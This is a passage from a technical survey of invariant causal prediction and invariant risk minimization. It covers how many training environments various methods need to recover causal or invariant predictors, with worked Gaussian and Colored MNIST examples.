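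Because the correspondence is one-to-one, the search stays hard even when there is at most one such set to find. Gu and colleagues show that it is just as hard to estimate the coefficients approximately, to within a relative squared error of 1/(20d), where d is the number of candidates. In sparse regression, by contrast, fast algorithms can usually predict reasonably well even if they select the wrong variables.

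Comparing coefficients alone is a weaker check than ICP's. Suppose Y has variance 1, and its effect X₂ equals Y/2 plus noise of variance 1 in one environment and 2Y plus noise of variance 1 in the other. Regressing Y on X₂ gives a coefficient of 0.4 in both, so X₂ looks invariant. But the residual variances are 0.8 and 0.2, a difference ICP would detect. The search remains NP-hard under the stricter criterion, according to Gu and colleagues.

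These worst-case results do not show that a typical dataset is hard, or that the hardest ones take exponential time. For example, if the true parents are uncorrelated with one another in every environment, one can test each candidate separately and discard any whose own regression coefficient changes across environments. Gu and colleagues build a practical method on this idea, penalising each variable by how much predictions that use it vary across environments. Their method can also examine larger groups of variables, which takes longer but requires weaker assumptions.

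### The whole causal graph from three environments

ICP assumes only that the mechanism of Y stays fixed. With stronger assumptions, very few environments can reveal much more. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, prove that three environments, one base and two auxiliary, determine the entire causal graph for arbitrary nonlinear mechanisms, regardless of the number of variables.

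The following must hold in all three environments:

- Every variable has the same mechanism, not just Y. This rules out hard interventions.
- The causal graph has no loops.
- The map from the noise terms to the observed variables is smooth and invertible, so that exact knowledge of the mechanisms would allow one to calculate the noise from the data.
- The noise terms are independent of one another, with no hidden common causes and no selection of samples.
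- The distributions satisfy faithfulness, in a version that also covers the ratios described below.

The noise distribution of every variable must vary across environments. The two auxiliary environments must also differ from the base environment in different ways.

To see why so few environments are enough, take two variables, with X₁ causing X₂, and let s₁ and s₂ be their noise terms. The log-density of the data in environment e is

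log pᵉ(x) = log pᵉ(s₁) + log pᵉ(s₂) + V(x),

where V(x) accounts for how the mechanisms stretch or compress space. Since the mechanisms are fixed, V is the same everywhere, and subtracting an auxiliary environment from the base removes it. Differentiating the result with respect to x₂ gives

(∂s₂/∂x₂) · d/ds₂ [log p⁰(s₂) − log pᵉ(s₂)].

The factor ∂s₂/∂x₂ is unknown, but it too depends only on the mechanisms, so dividing the expression for one auxiliary environment by the expression for the other cancels it. The resulting ratio R₂ depends on s₂ alone, so it is independent of X₁. The corresponding ratio R₁, obtained by differentiating with respect to x₁, generally involves both noise terms and is therefore dependent on X₂.

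One can therefore identify a variable with no effects by checking whether its ratio is independent of all the other variables. Removing that variable and repeating the test puts the variables in causal order, after which standard methods recover the graph. The base environment and two comparisons are enough because subtraction removes one unknown quantity and division removes the other. Each environment changes the noise of every variable at once, so more variables do not require more environments.

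A linear example shows what the environments have to do. Let X₁ = S₁ and X₂ = X₁ + S₂, with Gaussian noise of mean zero. In the base environment the precisions (inverse variances) of S₁ and S₂ are both 1. If they are 2 and 3 in one auxiliary environment and 3 and 2 in the other, then

R₂ = 2 and R₁ = (s₁ − 2s₂)/(2s₁ − s₂).

R₂ is constant, so it is independent of X₁. R₁ is not independent of X₂, since R₁ equals 1 only when s₁ = −s₂, which makes X₂ zero. If the precisions in the second auxiliary environment are changed to 3 and 5, both differences from the base are exactly twice those in the first auxiliary environment, so both ratios are always ½. The three environments still differ, but the ratios can no longer be used to tell which variable is the cause.

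Montagna and Locatello tested the method on simulated graphs with 3,000 samples per environment. They measured the share of true arrows that contradict the estimated order, which is about 0.5 for random guessing. The error was about 0.1 with three variables and 0.3 with twenty. Using five or seven environments gave no clear improvement over three, as expected from the theorem. The remaining errors must therefore come mostly from estimation, and an error of 0.3 is far from the perfect recovery that the theorem guarantees with unlimited data. No one has yet tested the method on real data, and Montagna and Locatello acknowledge that requiring every noise term to shift is a strong condition for a large graph.

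Montagna and Locatello's algorithm runs in polynomial time. This is consistent with the hardness result because they forbid arbitrary changes between environments in the relations among the candidates. Gu and colleagues allow such changes, and their hardness proof relies on them, using candidates that are uncorrelated in one environment and correlated in the other.

### Which interventions are worth making

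The number of environments that ICP needs also depends on the interventions in them. For linear models with Gaussian noise, *Causal inference using invariant prediction* proves that ICP can find all the parents if the laboratory intervenes on each candidate separately. With 100 candidates, this takes 101 environments, one for each intervention and one with no intervention. But two environments are enough if one has no intervention and the other randomly rescales or shifts the noise of every candidate at once.

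Intervening on just one variable is sometimes enough to find all the parents of Y. In the worked example at the start of this section, changing the variance of X₁ revealed only X₁. Suppose the laboratory leaves X₁ alone and raises the variance of the noise in X₂ from 1 to 3. The residual variance then changes from 6 to 8 for the empty set and from 2 to 4 for {X₁}, while the coefficient for {X₂} changes from 1.5 to 1.25. Only {X₁, X₂} is still invariant, so ICP finds both parents. This works because X₂ is the "youngest" parent, the one that causes no other parent of Y. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* proves that intervening on the youngest parent almost always identifies all the parents, provided that every other parent has an arrow into it.

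An intervention on the right variable can be uninformative if its value is poorly chosen. Let X₂ := −X₁ + noise and Y := X₁ + X₂ + noise, where X₁ has mean zero and the same distribution as the noise in X₂. Suppose the laboratory collects data without intervening, then with X₁ set to 0, and then with X₂ set to 0. It has now intervened on every candidate, but Y has the same distribution in all three environments, because each intervention set a variable to its usual average and the effects canceled. ICP therefore accepts the empty set and identifies no parents. Setting the variables to 1 instead would have identified both. Intervening on a variable unrelated to all the others doesn't help at any value, however many times the laboratory does it.

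## How many environments a linear invariant representation needs

Invariant causal prediction searches among subsets of the measured variables. That does not work for a photograph, where a useful feature such as an animal's shape depends on thousands of pixels together. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) searches among representations, which can combine all the measurements. There are infinitely many representations, even if we allow only linear ones, and ruling out the misleading ones can take many more environments.

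### The constrained problem

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the data X into features, and a function w turns the features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average error in environment e, the problem that Arjovsky and colleagues pose is to choose Φ and w so as to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)
subject to w ∈ argmin_u Rᵉ(u ∘ Φ) for every training environment e.

The constraint means that refitting w in any single environment, with Φ fixed, would not improve the fit there. For squared error and an unrestricted w, this is equivalent to requiring the average of Y given the features to be the same in every environment where those feature values occur. Many representations can satisfy the constraint, and the objective selects the most accurate of them.

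In the three-variable example from the first section, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, the representation Φ(X) = X₁ satisfies the constraint and Φ(X) = X₂ does not.

The theorems below assume unlimited data from each environment and a constraint that holds exactly. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty called IRMv1, which the next section examines.

### Each environment as an equation

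If Φ and w are both linear, the prediction is vᵀX for a single vector v of d coefficients. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that some Φ and w satisfying the constraint produce v if and only if

vᵀ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 for every training environment e.

Multiplying all the coefficients by a common factor must not reduce the error in any environment. This condition gives one equation in d unknowns for each environment. For squared error, the solutions of each equation form an ellipsoid that passes through the origin. Each added environment usually removes one degree of freedom, because intersecting its ellipsoid with the others lowers the dimension of the solution set by one.

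For the three-variable example, write v = (a, b) for the coefficients on X₁ and X₂. The equation is

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

With σ² = 10 alone, the solutions form an ellipse that contains the causal rule (1, 0) but also (0, 0.952) and (0.091, 0.909), the two regressions that use X₂. Requiring the equation to hold for σ² = 20 as well forces the bracket to be zero, so b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. Two environments are therefore enough here for IRM to return (1, 0), which is more accurate than predicting zero.

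The general result is Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues. It assumes that Y = γᵀZ₁ + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of the latent variables Z₁. The data X are a fixed linear mixture of Z₁ and other latent variables Z₂, which may be correlated with both Z₁ and ε in ways that change between environments. It must be possible to recover Z₁ linearly from X. Suppose that Φ has rank r, meaning that it outputs r linearly independent features. The theorem states that if Φ satisfies the constraint in the training environments, it also satisfies it in all others, provided that the training environments lie in "linear general position". This condition has two parts:

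- There are more than d − r + d/r training environments.
- For every nonzero vector x, the vectors E[XᵉXᵉᵀ]x − E[Xᵉεᵉ] from the different environments span more than d − r dimensions.

To prove the result, let x be the difference between the learned coefficients and the causal ones. The constraint then implies that Φ maps each vector in the second condition to zero. Since Φ has rank r, it maps only a (d − r)-dimensional space to zero. The vectors span more dimensions than that unless x = 0, so the learned coefficients must be the causal ones.

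With 100 measured variables and a representation of rank 10, the theorem requires more than 90 + 10 environments, so at least 101. At rank 50, it requires at least 53. Higher-rank representations keep more of the data and need fewer environments, but the theorem does not guarantee that IRM will find one.

Arjovsky and colleagues show that, given enough environments, almost all choices of covariance matrices satisfy the second condition. But real interventions are not random choices of matrices. In the three-variable example, only σ² changes, and for x = (1, 0) the vector is (σ², 0) in every environment. These vectors span one dimension, but the condition requires two, so no number of such environments reaches general position. The first condition alone requires four environments, although two already identify the causal rule. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. With 20 measured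 variables, it requires 13 environments at rank 10. In simulations with that many variables and only three environments, their method's coefficients were usually orders of magnitude more accurate than those of ordinary training.

### A sharp threshold in a Gaussian model

An upper bound of this kind does not tell us what happens with fewer environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, answer that for a simple classification model. The label Y is +1 or −1. Given the label, there are d_c invariant features Z_c and d_e environment-dependent features Z_e, with

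Z_c ~ N(Yμ_c, σ_c²I) and Z_e ~ N(Yμ_e, σ_e²I).

Only the mean μ_e and variance σ_e² change between environments. The data are an invertible linear function of all the features. In a task of telling cows from camels, Z_c might describe the animal's shape and Z_e the landscape behind it. The best prediction of Y from Z_c is invariant because the joint distribution of Z_c and Y is the same in every environment. The model does not require Z_c to cause Y.

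Let E be the number of training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a threshold for linear IRM:

- If E > d_e, then under mild conditions on the means and variances, every representation that satisfies the constraint and has a nonzero w ignores Z_e completely.
- If E ≤ d_e and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some representation that uses Z_e satisfies the constraint and has a lower error than the best predictor based on Z_c alone.

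Below the threshold, even a perfect optimiser returns a predictor that relies on environment-dependent features, because IRM selects the more accurate solution. The threshold is lower than in Theorem 9. With three invariant and six environment-dependent features, it is seven environments, compared with ten under Theorem 9 at rank 3.

The reason for the threshold lies in how one predicts a label from a Gaussian feature. If a feature T has mean Ym and variance v given the label, the log-odds of Y = +1 are (2m/v)T plus a constant, so the best coefficient on T is 2m/v. Now take a unit vector p and let T = pᵀZ_e. Its mean is Y·pᵀμ_e and its variance is σ_e². T therefore passes as an invariant feature if

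pᵀμ_e / σ_e² has the same value in every training environment.

These are E linear equations in the d_e coordinates of p. When the means are linearly independent, which is possible only if E ≤ d_e, the equations have a solution with a nonzero common value. T then carries information about the label, and adding it to Z_c lowers the error in every training environment.

### Two misleading dimensions

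Suppose two environment-dependent features have variance 1, and their means are (1, 0) in one training environment and (0, 1) in the other. Neither feature is stable alone, because each predicts the label in one environment and is useless in the other. But the mean along p = (1, 1)/√2 is 0.71 in both environments. The feature T = pᵀZ_e therefore has the same distribution given the label in both, and the same best coefficient, 1.41.

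Suppose that a new environment has mean (−1, −1). The mean of T given Y = +1 becomes −1.41, so T tends to indicate the wrong label. In the table, we add a single invariant feature with mean Y/2 and variance 1, and assume that the two labels are equally common.

| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy at mean (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature alone | 69% | 69% |
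| T alone | 76% | 8% |
| Invariant feature and T | 81% | 19% |

IRM selects the predictor in the last row. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, ordinary logistic regression on the pooled data gives the same predictor, so the invariance constraint provides no improvement.

A third training environment with mean (1, −1) exposes the problem. There T has mean zero given either label, so its best coefficient is 0 instead of 1.41. No other direction can replace it. Suppose that the representation outputs AZ_c + BZ_e for some matrices A and B. When all the variances are equal, refitting gives the same w everywhere only if Bμ_e is the same in every environment, so B must send every difference between the means to zero. The differences here include (1, −1) and (0, 1), which span the plane, and therefore B = 0. In d_e dimensions this takes d_e independent differences, and hence d_e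 + 1 environments. (The formal theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues also requires the variances to differ in a certain way, but with equal variances this direct argument is sufficient.)

The third mean helps only if it lies off the straight line through (1, 0) and (0, 1). A mean of (½, ½) or (3, −2) would leave T untouched, because both points are on that line. Adding more environments on the line would not help, however many there were or however far apart.

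Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold by simulation, with three invariant and six environment-dependent features. The invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, while the environment-dependent ones allowed 99.8% as long as the test data resembled the training data. With up to six training environments, IRM mostly behaved like ordinary training and failed badly when the means changed sign. With seven or more, it came close to the ideal invariant predictor. In some runs it succeeded with exactly six, possibly because only one misleading direction remains and the optimiser may miss it. The optimisation was unstable and often collapsed to the ordinary solution unless the researchers carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

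### Predictors that ignore the invariant features altogether

Below the threshold, IRM's solution can be far from the invariant predictor, with a large contribution from Z_e. In the second row of the table, T satisfies the constraint without the invariant feature and is more accurate than that feature in training.

Rosenfeld and colleagues give a general condition for this. Write μ̃ for the common value of pᵀμ_e/σ_e², taking the direction p that makes it largest. When E ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent, a predictor that uses only environment-dependent features beats the best invariant predictor in every environment where

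σ_e μ̃ > ‖μ_c‖/σ_c,

provided that the labels are not too unbalanced. Each side measures how well a set of features separates the two labels. In the example, the left side is 0.71 and the right side is 0.5.

More environments make this condition harder to meet, even when E is below the threshold. If the E means are perpendicular with length 1 and all variances are 1, the left side is 1/√E. With an invariant feature of strength 0.5, the purely environment-dependent predictor therefore loses its advantage at four environments. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' numerical examples, it kept its advantage until E was on the order of d_e − d_c, which is large when most features depend on the environment. IRM can still fail after this predictor loses its advantage. Until E exceeds d_e, IRM's best solution puts some weight on T, and a new environment can move the mean of T arbitrarily far in the wrong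 direction.

### Comparing whole distributions

IRM tests only one consequence of invariance, that the best prediction from the features stays the same across environments. In the Gaussian model, the full distribution of the invariant features given the label is also the same in every environment. A method that tests for this can need far fewer environments than IRM.

Suppose instead that Z_e has variance 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. IRM still fails, because the direction (1, 2)/√5 has mean 0.45 in the first environment and 0.89 in the second, and dividing each mean by the variance gives 0.45 in both. The feature passes IRM's test even though its variance doubles, which comparing the variances would reveal.

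Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, build a method called ISR-Cov on this comparison. It computes the covariance matrix of X among examples with Y = +1 in two environments and subtracts one matrix from the other. The contribution of Z_c cancels, which leaves

(σ₁² − σ₂²)KKᵀ,

where K is the matrix through which Z_e enters the data. Any direction in which this difference is zero contains no trace of Z_e. The method keeps those directions and trains an ordinary classifier on them. Two environments are enough, whether there are two environment-dependent features or two thousand.

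This works because a single change of environment alters the variance of every environment-dependent feature. In a more general model where only one of a hundred such features changed its variance, comparing the two environments would reveal only that one. If the variances are equal, as in the original example, the difference is the zero matrix and ISR-Cov can't identify the invariant features. If they are close, sampling error can hide the difference, so Wang and colleagues combine the results from several pairs of environments. ISR-Cov also requires the number of invariant features, which has to be known or inferred from the number of directions in which the variance doesn't differ.

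Wang and colleagues also propose ISR-Mean, which does not require the variances to differ. The average of X among examples with Y = +1 varies between environments only along directions that involve Z_e. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies, separates these directions from the rest. ISR-Mean needs d_e + 1 environments, as many as IRM, but it avoids IRM's difficult optimisation. In simulations with five features of each type and 10,000 samples per environment, it reliably matched the ideal predictor once there were six environments. ISR-Cov needed only two when the variances differed.

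More classes can reduce the number of environments needed by methods based on averages. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) uses the averages of all k classes and needs d_e/k + 1 environments, with the fraction rounded up. For 100 environment-dependent features and ten classes, that is 11 environments instead of 101. The averages of different classes must move in sufficiently different directions. The second class in the two-class model above doesn't reduce the number because its means are mirror images of the first class's means.

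### Matching features in rounds

ISR-Cov depends on a very simple pattern of variances. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) allows the environment-dependent features to have a general covariance matrix of the form Σ̄ₑ + GₑGₑᵀ in each environment, where Σ̄ₑ is arbitrary apart from a bound on its size, and the entries of Gₑ are independent standard Gaussian draws. The random part, GₑGₑᵀ, makes it unlikely that the covariances of different environments agree by chance.

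Their algorithm divides the training environments into groups and uses a new group in each round:

1. Find the projection of the data with the most dimensions for which the covariance given Y is the same throughout the group.
2. Replace the data by this projection and move to the next group.
3. Stop when only as many dimensions remain as there are invariant features, and train a classifier on them.

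A projection onto r dimensions has an r × r covariance matrix, so each environment imposes about r² equations on about rd unknowns. By this rough count, matching all the environments at once would take more than d/r of them. Working in rounds takes fewer, because each round roughly halves the number of environment-dependent dimensions that remain. A thousand such dimensions take about ten rounds. Each round needs a new group of environments because a projection that fits one group by chance is unlikely to fit another. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, on the order of log d_e environments are enough to recover the ideal invariant predictor, ignoring smaller factors.

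The random covariances do not help IRM. Chen and colleagues prove that with E ≤ d_e environments and linearly independent means, some direction made entirely of environment-dependent features still passes IRM's test. Each environment again contributes one ellipsoid through the origin. In two dimensions, two ellipses that cross at the origin must cross at least once more, and the second crossing is the misleading direction. The proof extends this to higher dimensions. Under the same assumptions, Chen and colleagues also give cases in which any linear classifier that is accurate enough in all the training environments is wrong at least half the time when the means change sign.

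Chen and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with 3 invariant and 32 environment-dependent features, using 3 to 15 environments and 1,000 samples from each. Iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy. Chen and colleagues also mention a simpler algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments under their assumptions, but they consider it too brittle to use outside the model. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) also gives a logarithmic count, but for the different goal of recovering the latent variables themselves.

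Feature matching compares whole distributions, so it can discard a causal feature whose distribution changes between environments. In the three-variable example, the variance of X₁ changes between environments, both overall and given Y. Feature matching would therefore discard X₁, the only cause of Y, whereas IRM keeps it. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same example to argue against requiring features to have the same distribution in every environment. The choice between the methods depends on which kind of stability is plausible, and that is hard to judge from a small number of environments.

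Another option is to require only approximate invariance in most new environments. *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (2022) assumes that the training environments are drawn at random from a family of linear causal models related by interventions. On the order of n⁴/δ such environments are enough for approximate invariance to carry over to unseen members of the family with probability 1 − δ. If n is the number of variables, ten variables and δ = 0.1 give 100,000 environments before any constant factor, which is impractical. For some restricted families of interventions, the paper gives bounds that do not depend on n.

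### Fewer or more representations to choose from

The number of environments also depends on which representations a method may consider. In the example with means (1, 0) and (0, 1), two environments are enough if we observe the two environment-dependent features directly and Φ may only select variables, not combine them. The best coefficient on the first feature is 2 in one environment and 0 in the other. For the second feature it is 0 and then 2, and with both features the best coefficients are (2, 0) and then (0, 2). No selection that includes either feature is therefore invariant. The misleading direction was a sum of the two features, which Φ cannot form by selecting variables.

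Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024) show in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* that two environments can suffice for variable selection, even when Y depends nonlinearly on the selected variables. Their method minimises the pooled error plus a penalty. For each environment, the penalty measures the squared gap between the model's prediction and the best prediction the same variables allow there. The main condition is that if a set of variables would bias the pooled prediction, the best prediction from that set must differ between environments. If the difference is small for some such set, the method needs a heavier penalty and more data.

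The contrast with IRM comes from the number of candidates. A set of d variables has only finitely many subsets, so one sufficiently varied pair of environments can rule out every harmful subset at once. Linear combinations form a continuum, and each environment removes only one dimension from it. In an appendix, Gu and colleagues remark that a linear representation requires a number of environments proportional to its dimension. They conjecture that no finite number is enough for a nonparametric representation, which may be any function of the data.

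A small calculation makes the conjecture plausible. Suppose there is one environment-dependent feature Z_e with variance 1, and its mean is 1 in one training environment and 2 in the other. Linear IRM rejects Z_e because its best coefficient is 2 in the first environment and 4 in the second. But suppose a new feature T equals +1 if Z_e is between 0 and 3 or below −3, and equals −1 otherwise. T agrees with the label 81.9% of the time in both environments. (The two rates differ by about 0.00003, and moving the cut-offs from ±3 to ±3.0002 removes the difference.) If the means change sign, T agrees with the label only 18.1% of the time.

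In this model, the same construction works for any finite number of training environments, as long as no mean is zero or the negative of another. Gaussian densities with different means are linearly independent, so there is a function of Z_e, with values between 0 and 1, whose average given Y = +1 is the same in every training environment and whose average given Y = −1 is also the same in every one, but lower. By a theorem of Lyapunov on continuous distributions, there is then a set of values of Z_e whose probabilities equal these averages. Whether Z_e falls in that set therefore appears to be an invariant feature. The set becomes more complicated with more environments, and a restriction on the complexity of Φ could exclude it. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a different misleading nonlinear representation for the penalised version of IRM.

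A few environments can still be enough when the problem has special structure. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) describes a nonlinear family of problems in which the most accurate invariant representation recovers the latent cause exactly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) studies a problem with two binary features, one of them environment-dependent, and proves that two environments determine all the invariant predictors. The two features have only four combinations of values, and a representation can only group these combinations, in one of 15 ways.

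## Nonlinear representations and trainable invariance penalties

The thresholds in the previous section assume a linear representation and an optimiser that satisfies the invariance constraint exactly. A neural network trained on images has a nonlinear representation and is trained by gradient descent, so the constraint has to be replaced with a penalty that gradient descent can reduce. Either change can let in misleading predictors that the ideal linear theory rules out.

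### Turning the constraint into a gradient penalty

IRM requires w to be optimal on top of the representation Φ in every training environment. Checking this directly would mean refitting w in each environment every time Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues instead penalise w's distance from optimality, and derive a usable penalty in three steps.

For squared error and a linear w, the obvious penalty is the squared distance between w and the best coefficients in each environment. It behaves badly. Take the three-variable example, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, and let Φ(X) = (X₁, cX₂) with w = (1, 0). The prediction is X₁ whatever c is, but the representation is invariant only if c = 0. At σ² = 10 the best coefficients are 0.091 and 0.909/c, so for any nonzero c the penalty is

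0.83(1 + 1/c²).

This is about 83 at c = 0.1 and 0.83 at c = 10. It drops to zero at exactly c = 0, but an optimiser that starts anywhere else will reduce it by giving X₂ more weight.

The second step removes the division by c. The best coefficients solve the normal equations E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], so one can penalise the amount by which w violates these equations:

‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖².

In the example this equals 100c², which is smooth and leads the optimiser to c = 0.

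A loophole remains. Multiplying Φ by 0.01 and w by 100 changes no prediction, but it divides the penalty by 10,000. Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing w at the number 1 and letting Φ be the whole predictor. For squared error, the violation is then half the derivative of the error with respect to w, and that derivative also exists for other losses. The result is IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ(dRᵉ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²].

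With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. A very large λ enforces the condition from the linear case that rescaling the predictions must not reduce the error in any environment. Arjovsky and colleagues estimate the derivative on two independent batches of data and multiply the estimates, because the square of a single noisy estimate is too large on average.

The original constraint was stricter because it required that no function of the features, however complicated, could improve the fit. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that a representation that always outputs zero passes the gradient test even if the average of Y is not zero. They expected the error term to rule out such cases, but left open whether some non-invariant predictor could satisfy both terms.

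### Penalising differences in error

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) proposed a simpler penalty in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Their method, V-REx, minimises

average of Rᵉ + λ · (variance of Rᵉ across the training environments).

Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that V-REx assumes more than IRM does, because it also requires the spread of Y given the features to be stable.

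In the three-variable example that spread changes, so V-REx penalises the causal rule, whose error is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A linear rule with coefficients a and b has the error

σ²[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b².

This is the same at both values of σ² only if the bracket is zero, which requires a = 0 and b = 1. The only linear rule with no V-REx penalty therefore predicts Y by X₂. Its error is 1 in both environments, and it has a lower V-REx objective than the causal rule at every λ, even though it fails completely when someone intervenes on X₂. IRMv1 penalises this rule because multiplying its predictions by about 0.95 would reduce the error.

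V-REx doesn't remove the need for many environments either. The misleading feature T in the previous section was equally accurate in both training environments, so a predictor that uses it also has no V-REx penalty. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that V-REx can select environment-dependent features when there are at most as many environments as such features.

### The evidence from Colored MNIST

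The original evidence that IRMv1 can work on images comes from Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and then flipped the label with probability 0.25. They coloured each image red or green to match its final label, except that the colour disagreed with the label 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does during training, but a classifier that relies on it does badly in the test environment.

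| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The accuracies are averages over ten runs. The flipped labels limit any rule based on shape alone to 75% accuracy, so IRMv1 came fairly close to the ideal.

The tuning makes this result less impressive. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1 using accuracy in the test environment, but chose those for ordinary training arbitrarily. In the paper's rerun with 100 random settings for each method, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test error. But the run that best minimised the IRMv1 objective on the training data did worse at test time than always predicting zero, and someone without access to the test environment might well have picked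 that run.

Two environments were enough here because Colored MNIST reduces to the problem with two binary features from the previous section, in which a representation can only group four combinations of values. Let X₁ be an image's digit group and X₂ its colour, and write both bits and the label Y as +1 or −1. Each bit is a copy of Y whose sign is flipped at random, with probability α for X₁ and βₑ for X₂. In Colored MNIST, α is 0.25, and βₑ is 0.1 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other. A grouping is invariant if the average of Y in each group does not depend on βₑ. Grouping by colour is not invariant, since the average of Y among images with X₂ = 1 is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. Grouping by digit is invariant, with averages of ±0.5. The only other invariant groupings put all the images together or separate those whose bits agree from those whose bits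 disagree, and both predict zero for every image. Any two different values of βₑ are enough to rule out every grouping that is not invariant.

This reasoning extends beyond two bits. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* proves that if the data take finitely many values and their probabilities are analytic functions of some parameter (meaning that power series describe them), then almost any two environments determine all the exactly invariant predictors. Continuity alone is not enough. For example, if α stays at 0.1 over the first quarter of the parameter's range and then starts to change, the digit would look like a reliable guide in every environment from that first quarter, and even infinitely many of them would not reveal the later change.

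### A non-invariant predictor that passes the gradient test

We can also use the two-bit model to answer the question that Arjovsky and colleagues left open. Suppose the digit is more reliable, with α = 0.1, and βₑ is 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments. The only predictors that satisfy the original IRM constraint are then 0 and 0.8X₁.

Now apply the gradient test to a predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂. Write a = 1 − 2α = 0.8 and bₑ = 1 − 2βₑ, which is 0.6 or 0.5. The derivative is zero if

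w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂abₑ = w₁a + w₂bₑ.

Subtracting the equation for one environment from the equation for the other leaves 2w₁w₂a = w₂. So either w₂ = 0, which gives the two invariant predictors, or w₁ = 1/(2a) = 0.625. In the second case, substituting back gives w₂ = ±√(½ − 1/(4a²)) = ±0.331. The predictor

0.625X₁ + 0.331X₂

therefore passes the test, though it uses colour.

It passes because two errors cancel. When both bits are 1, it predicts 0.956, which is higher than the best predictions in the two environments (0.946 and 0.929). When X₁ = 1 and X₂ = −1, it predicts 0.294, which is lower than the best predictions (0.385 and 0.500). Scaling all the predictions up would worsen the first error, and scaling them down would worsen the second. Refitting each value separately would reveal both errors, but IRMv1 never does this.

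The table gives half the average squared error of each predictor. In the last column, colour usually points to the wrong label.

| Predictor | βₑ = 0.2 (training) | βₑ = 0.25 (training) | βₑ = 0.9 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM, 0.8X₁ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Raising λ increases the weight on colour from 0.25 under ordinary training to 0.33. Adding environments would not help as long as βₑ stays below 0.28 in all of them. The misleading solution doesn't depend on βₑ, so it passes the test in every environment, and IRMv1 selects it because its training error is lower than that of 0.8X₁.

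All three predictors in the table have the same sign as X₁, so they assign the same labels and are right 90% of the time, but their confidence suffers. The extra solutions exist only if α is below 0.146 or above 0.854, so the gradient test fails when the digit is a very good guide (or a reliably wrong one). At the original α = 0.25, there are no extra solutions. V-REx happens to succeed in this example, although it fails in another that the gradient test solves. With a very large λ, its best predictor that is linear in the two bits is 0.8X₁.

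The failure was milder in real networks. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* trained them on Colored MNIST with these probabilities and found about the same test error for IRMv1 and ordinary training. In theory IRMv1 should have done worse, but these networks did not reach the exact optimum. The gap between the two methods was more visible when the network processed shape and colour separately, as the two-bit model does.

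Sampling error adds a further difficulty, because a predictor that is exactly invariant in the underlying distributions will not be exactly invariant in a finite dataset. The paper simulates this by slightly changing the flip probabilities in three environments, for example from 0.25 and 0.1 to 0.245 and 0.105. Requiring the derivative to be exactly zero in all three then leaves only the predictor that always outputs zero. The change has little effect on IRMv1 at moderate λ, but as λ grows, IRMv1 abruptly switches to the zero predictor. A suitable λ therefore depends on the number of samples, and nobody had a principled way to choose it.

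Even with the exact constraint and unlimited data, IRM can select the wrong predictor if several are invariant. The same paper constructs a case in which both X₁ and X₂ have a stable relation to Y, but no invariant predictor can use both. X₂ takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and in the training environments it is rarely 0, which makes it slightly more useful than X₁. IRM therefore selects X₂. In other environments X₂ is almost always 0 and carries almost no information about Y, whereas X₁ remains as useful as before.

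### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

With nonlinear representations, a predictor can behave perfectly on nearly all the training data and still rely on environment-dependent features elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct such a predictor in Theorem 6.1. They keep the Gaussian model of the previous section, with invariant features Z_c and d_e environment-dependent features Z_e, but allow any mixing function that loses no information. A sufficiently flexible representation can then compute Z_c and Z_e from the data and treat different regions differently.

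Suppose that Z_e has variance 1 in every direction. Draw a ball of radius √(εd_e) around the mean μ_e of each training environment and another around −μ_e, since the mean is Yμ_e and Y is +1 or −1. Here ε is any number above 1. The representation does the following:

- Inside the balls, it outputs Z_c and replaces Z_e with zeros.
- Outside the balls, it outputs both Z_c and Z_e.

The classifier on top uses the coefficients that ordinary training would choose. The combination is therefore the ideal invariant predictor inside the balls and the ordinary predictor outside them.

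The fraction of training data outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

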